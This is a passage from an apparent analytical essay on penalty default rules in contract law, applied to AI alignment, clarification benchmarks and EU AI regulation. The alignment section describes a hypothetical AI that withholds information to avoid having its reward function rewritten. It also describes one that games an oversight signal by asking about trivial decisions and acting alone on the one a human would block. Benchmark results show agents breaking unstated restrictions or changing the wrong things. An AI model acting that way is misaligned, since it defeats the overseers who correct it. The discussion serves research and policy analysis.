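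The penalty default exists, but Boardman argues that it works badly. It is meant to inform policyholders, who are hard to inform, and even a more precise exclusion is one clause among many in a long document. In some cases, she argues, the doctrine worsens the misunderstanding between insurer and customer.

Insurers also have little reason to avoid the penalty. Many use the same policy language, often drafted by an industry body, the Insurance Services Office. If an unfavourable reading costs every insurer 2 dollars per policy, they can all raise premiums by 2 dollars without losing customers to one another. An insurer that redrafts the clause alone has to pay its lawyers and can't be sure how courts will read the new wording. The penalty therefore falls on the policyholders it was supposed to help.

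Boardman adds that a court can see that a clause is unclear but usually cannot tell whether the insurer was hiding something or had not thought of the problem. A penalty makes much less sense if the insurer simply overlooked it. She expects similar trouble with other standard-form consumer contracts, and suggests the doctrine might work better if it aimed to inform courts, which do read the clauses.

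### Getting out of a default

All these arguments assume that a party who dislikes a default can replace it. When opting out is expensive, the party may be stuck with it, a long-standing concern that Ben-Shahar and Pottow take up in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (2006). In Adler's pool, a party may also keep a default it dislikes even when new wording would cost nothing, because asking for a different term can itself reveal unfavorable information.

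Some parties do not know that the default rule is one they would want to replace. If all shippers believe that the law covers their full losses, Adler notes, the Hadley rule will not lead them to disclose anything. Full liability would then be the penalty default because, as Craswell explains, carriers do know the law and would have to write any limit into the contract.

Much also depends on the altering rule, which determines what parties must do or say to replace a default. Under the foreseeability test that courts now use, telling the carrier about a special loss can be enough to make the carrier liable for it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took a stricter view in 1903, holding a party liable only for what it could fairly be presumed to have agreed to. The difference still mattered in a 1986 case Johnston describes, in which a shipper said it had explained exactly what a failed delivery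 would cause. The carrier had allegedly answered that it could not guarantee delivery, and the court treated this as a refusal to accept the risk, which left the shipper without cover despite its disclosure.

Other altering rules are hard to satisfy even in writing. The obvious way to opt out of the Hadley rule is to name a sum payable on breach, but courts have been reluctant to enforce such clauses. Johnston considers this reluctance a serious problem for the theory. Courts do, however, routinely uphold daily deductions for late building work, including one of $2,000 a day on a dormitory for New York University's law school. In other areas, a default can be almost immutable. When insurers limited their pollution cover to "sudden and accidental" releases, more than one court held that "sudden" did not refer to time.

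An altering rule can also be too easy to satisfy. If a broker can claim part of a lost deposit by adding a line to a form that nobody reads, the broker escapes the penalty and the seller learns nothing. The law therefore has to require that the new term be noticeable, which makes opting out harder for everyone, including parties who already understand each other.

Schwartz and Scott doubt that the state should write defaults. In their account, the drafters lacked the local knowledge to write efficient rules for each trade, so they supplied broad standards instead. Bridgeman (2006), in *Default Rules, Penalty Default Rules, and New Formalism*, summarizes their wider position that contract law has very few true default rules and that the vague standards treated as default rules do more harm than good. Such a standard is also a weak penalty, because a firm that expects a court to supply a reasonable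 term has little reason to write its own.

A penalty default avoids part of this problem. Boardman observes that a court should find it easier to identify a term that one party dislikes than to work out what both would have agreed on. A court can set a missing quantity at zero, for example, without understanding the steel trade. But a lawmaker still needs local knowledge to judge whether the default will lead traders to disclose information, and whether that information is worth the cost of disclosing it.

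## What carries over to AI alignment and AI transparency rules

Engineers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning write a reward function, which scores what the system does in each situation. The system learns whatever behaviour scores highest. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the reward function to an incomplete contract, because no designer can foresee every situation. They cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the boat circled through the same targets without ever finishing the race. Reward misspecification is the difference between what a reward function rewards and what people value, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard it as routine and largely unavoidable.

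Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase of water appears in its path. The reward function rewards carrying boxes and includes nothing about vases, so the robot knocks the vase over, whereas a person hired on the same terms would walk around it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts have gaps and look for a counterpart to each in AI. Most are easy to match. AI designers fail to think of everything, save effort on unlikely cases, and want some things that no known technique can teach a machine. They also list gaps left to protect private information, and cite Ayres and Gertner only on this point. They add that strategic explanations for gaps "do not translate as obviously" to AI, since a machine does not bargain with its designer over its reward function.

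They do allow for strategic withholding in two cases. A designer may hide some data from a system because the system learns better without it. And a powerful system that expected its designer to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep its current one. This system would be much like the buyer who keeps quiet about how much the sweater matters.

### Implied terms for a robot

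Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield fill the gaps with implied terms rather than penalty defaults. Implied terms are unwritten obligations that law, custom or social norms add to a contract. The human worker avoids the vase because she expects other people to blame her for breaking it, and she might lose money, her job or her self-respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot to predict such reactions and assign a lower value to an action if the community would judge it wrong. A fixed list of norms would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps the patients believe it is sacred.

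This kind of gap-filling is close to a majoritarian default, because it supplies the term that most people would expect. It also gives people no reason to state their preferences. An owner who trusts the robot to work out that vases matter has no need to mention them, and discovers a wrong prediction when a vase breaks.

### Asking for help as a signal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come closest to information-forcing in a short passage about powerful systems that might resist correction. A designer cannot directly see such a system's aims. The passage draws on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, in which employers can observe job applicants' education but not their ability. If education is sufficiently harder for less able people, employers can offer educated applicants a wage high enough that more able people will get the education and less able people won't.

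Whether an AI system seeks human input before it acts could similarly be a sign of how well aligned it is. The further its goals are from the human's, the more it loses if the human overrules it, and so the less reason it has to ask.

Counting how often a system asks questions would not be enough, because the system could game the count. It could ask about 99 decisions where it loses little by deferring, then act without asking on the hundredth, where a human would have stopped it. By that measure, it would look more cooperative than a well-aligned system that asked ten times. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a better signal would depend on which actions the system asks about, but they do not work out a design.

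A penalty default would instead penalize people for leaving gaps in their instructions. For example, a system could be required not to act on any point its instructions leave open until somebody fills the gap. A missing instruction would then work like the missing quantity in a contract for steel bolts, because nothing would happen until whoever wanted something done was specific. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not propose this, and it would require a person or a machine to recognise the gaps reliably.

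### The contract view and language models

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, extend the argument to large language models in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They treat an action by the model and the reward for it as a contract. The reward usually comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so it is reliable only for the kinds of cases those people saw. If the reward favours long answers, for example, the language model becomes wordy without becoming more helpful.

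Their remedies, none of which penalises silence, include social norms, fairer ways of combining different groups' preferences, and written principles that a model uses to criticise its own answers. They also present an objection to the contract metaphor, which is that it makes alignment look like a designer's lack of information, when deciding what models should aim for is a political question. On that view, the gaps are an opportunity for the public to take part in that decision. If that is right, nobody is holding back the answer, so an information-forcing rule has little to offer.

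The 2018 caveat about bargaining is weaker now that language models negotiate contracts. In tests described in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), model agents got less value from their contracts than a simple program that makes concessions. They left out contingencies they could have expressed and broke contracts when it was convenient. The omissions are not necessarily strategic, since an agent that fails to think of a contingency leaves the same gap as one that withholds information.

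### Whether models notice the gap

Penalizing silence can't make a system ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models notice gaps on 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five deliberate gaps or contradictions, most of which appeared only as the model worked. The model could use a tool to question a simulated colleague, but the tool answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. Without those answers, the model almost always failed.

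Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and no model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks. Stronger models have come out since, but these models could already do the work when they had the facts.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions in a way that is hard to game. Recall is the share of gaps that the model asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a gap:

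- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. Asking harmless questions does not raise the score, because they find no gaps. But the researchers can calculate this score only because they created the gaps and listed them. Someone supervising a system in ordinary use has no such list, so the problem that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield identified remains.

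Models also tend to ask about some kinds of gaps and not others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the background information or the restrictions on what the agent could do were vague or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), 20,160 runs in all. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers used the same agent's results on the complete version to estimate what answers would have been worth.

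When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs, and answers to their questions would have raised their success rate to an estimated 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but broke the unstated restrictions every time they finished. Answers would have raised their success rate only from zero to 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked questions.

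The box-moving robot has the same problem. An agent may get stuck and ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry on without knowing what to leave alone. The zero is harsh, since agents were held to rules that nobody had told them. Still, some of the rules protected things like credentials, which a human employee would probably have left alone without being told.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents handle unclear instructions for maintaining software systems. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 jobs, such as deleting old files or undoing a release, and varied how clearly each version identified the action, its target and the damage a mistake could do. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. (The abstract gives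 the same figures for all runs.) Hints that a mistake would affect shared systems barely made them more cautious.

Ji and colleagues had turned off the prompts that ask a user to confirm each action. Leaving them on would make inaction the default, but users may not read them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such prompts. Most of those actions may well have been fine. But a user who approves everything replaces the default without telling the agent anything, much like a seller who signs a broker's form without reading it.

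Training affects whether models ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Li, Wu and Meng reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that telling models to ask did not solve the problem, because the models either asked about every query or asked vague questions. Training worked better, using one reward that measured how much more likely the right answer became after the user's reply and another that depended on whether the query was ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model on a version of their score, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks.

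So penalizing silence can work for AI systems, at least during training. But it works differently from a penalty default, which is supposed to make the miller compare the costs of speaking and staying silent each time he ships a shaft. Training instead gives the model a habit of asking.

### Penalty defaults in regulation

The analogy with contract law is closer when the informed party is a company. An AI developer knows how it built and tested a system and may have commercial reasons not to tell customers and regulators.

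*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) had already extended Ayres and Gertner's idea from contracts to regulation. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that applies unless the regulated party makes a satisfactory alternative arrangement. To get the alternative approved, a company has to disclose what it knows and sometimes find out things that nobody knew. Karkkainen adds that the alternative should ideally protect the environment at least as well as the default would.

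His leading example is California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986. A business must give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone it exposes to a listed toxic chemical, or face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. It is exempt if it can show the exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed for life. A factory may not know whom its fumes reach, so it can't be sure its warnings are adequate, and proving that the risk is small is also hard. But if the state sets a numerical limit for a chemical, a factory that stays below it is safe from lawsuits under Proposition 65, so polluters have an unusual reason to help regulators set limits and to supply the data.

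Karkkainen reports that California's airborne carcinogen emissions fell by 85% between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. The figures come from David Roe, who helped write Proposition 65. Other regulations also changed over the same period.

No scholar seems to have applied the term "penalty default" to AI rules. Reading the two European Union rules below as penalty defaults extends Karkkainen's idea and is not an established view of either law.

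### Evidence that a developer withholds

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for people injured by defective products. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Much of the evidence about a defect in an AI system is likely to be in the developer's test results and logs.

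Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the damage, but the court also presumes that the defect caused it if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

A developer can avoid the presumption by handing over the evidence, or rebut it by showing that the product was not defective. The presumption is a default about proof, but the underlying liability rule is immutable, because the developer cannot avoid liability to the injured person by contract.

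Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls the presumption a powerful incentive to cooperate. That is true for a developer whose records would clear it, but the incentive is weaker for one with a lot to hide. Suppose a claim is worth 100,000 euros, and the test records reveal a fault that also injured 200 other people, who have similar claims but don't know the cause. If the developer withholds the records, it loses at most 100,000 euros in this case. If it discloses them, it loses the same case and could face another 20 million euros in claims. The developer is like the shop that would rather lose an occasional sale than reveal its markup. The other victims could rely on the same presumption, but only if they knew enough to sue.

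The claimant's experts can examine what the developer hands over, but they may not be able to tell what is missing. The duty also covers only evidence the developer already has, which could discourage careful testing. Two other provisions limit what a developer gains by not testing. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, not on whether the developer looked.

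The information also comes late, because the directive leads to the disclosure of records only after somebody has been hurt. Even then, courts can keep trade secrets confidential, which makes disclosure less damaging to developers but less useful to everyone outside the case.

### Systems that are high-risk unless the provider objects

The EU's AI Act applies earlier, before a system goes on sale. An annex lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and the Act treats AI systems intended for them as high-risk. Their providers must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider assesses this itself, documents the assessment and shows it to the authorities if they ask.

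The European Commission later proposed ending the requirement that providers register these exempted systems in an EU database. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to keep the requirement in a simplified form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and providers must still document their assessments. The final law has been in force since 27 July 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes its changes from that agreement as mainly technical. The duties for listed high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains, so providers who stay silent will not face the penalty until then.

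The AI Act's rule looks like a penalty default because a provider that documents nothing keeps the heavier duties. It gives providers of harmless systems a reason to disclose, whereas the Hadley rule gives that reason to customers with a lot to lose. If a provider documents nothing, that should therefore be a sign that its system is risky.

This works only if claiming the exemption is harder for a provider of a risky system than for a provider of a harmless one. Suppose the high-risk duties cost 200,000 euros and a written assessment costs 5,000. A provider of a harmless system will write the assessment, but a provider of a risky one can write a similar document and save 195,000 euros. If the authorities check one assessment in 20, being caught would have to cost more than 3.9 million euros to deter the risky provider. Otherwise both kinds of provider claim the exemption, and the authorities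 learn little from the claim. If all providers instead pay for the high-risk duties, they may pass the cost on to customers, as Boardman found with insurers.

Registration helps because it shows the authorities which providers have exempted themselves. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Clear criteria would make a false assessment easier to spot. Vague standards put pressure on polluters under Proposition 65 because polluters had to prove that they were safe. But the AI Act lets providers make the first judgment on their own systems, so vagueness tends to help them.

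Requiring approval would make the exemption harder to abuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes something similar for the US government. Congress would ban certain government uses of AI by default. To lift the ban for one deployment, the president would have to submit a detailed description of the system, its safeguards and its authorised users, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Congress would then read the disclosure and could refuse the deployment. But passing a law for each deployment is slow, so even a harmless use could be delayed.

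### Duties with no way out

Many transparency rules simply require disclosure, which makes them immutable rules. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives California's training data law (Assembly Bill 2013) and the AI Act as examples of laws that require disclosure.

Since every developer must file the same kind of statement, only the contents can reveal anything about a particular developer. A regulator has to notice that the contents are missing or empty before it can respond. Under the product liability directive, a developer's failure to disclose evidence is itself enough for a court to presume a defect. A plain duty to disclose is the better choice when the public needs the information from every developer, because a penalty default lets any of them accept the harsh term and keep quiet.
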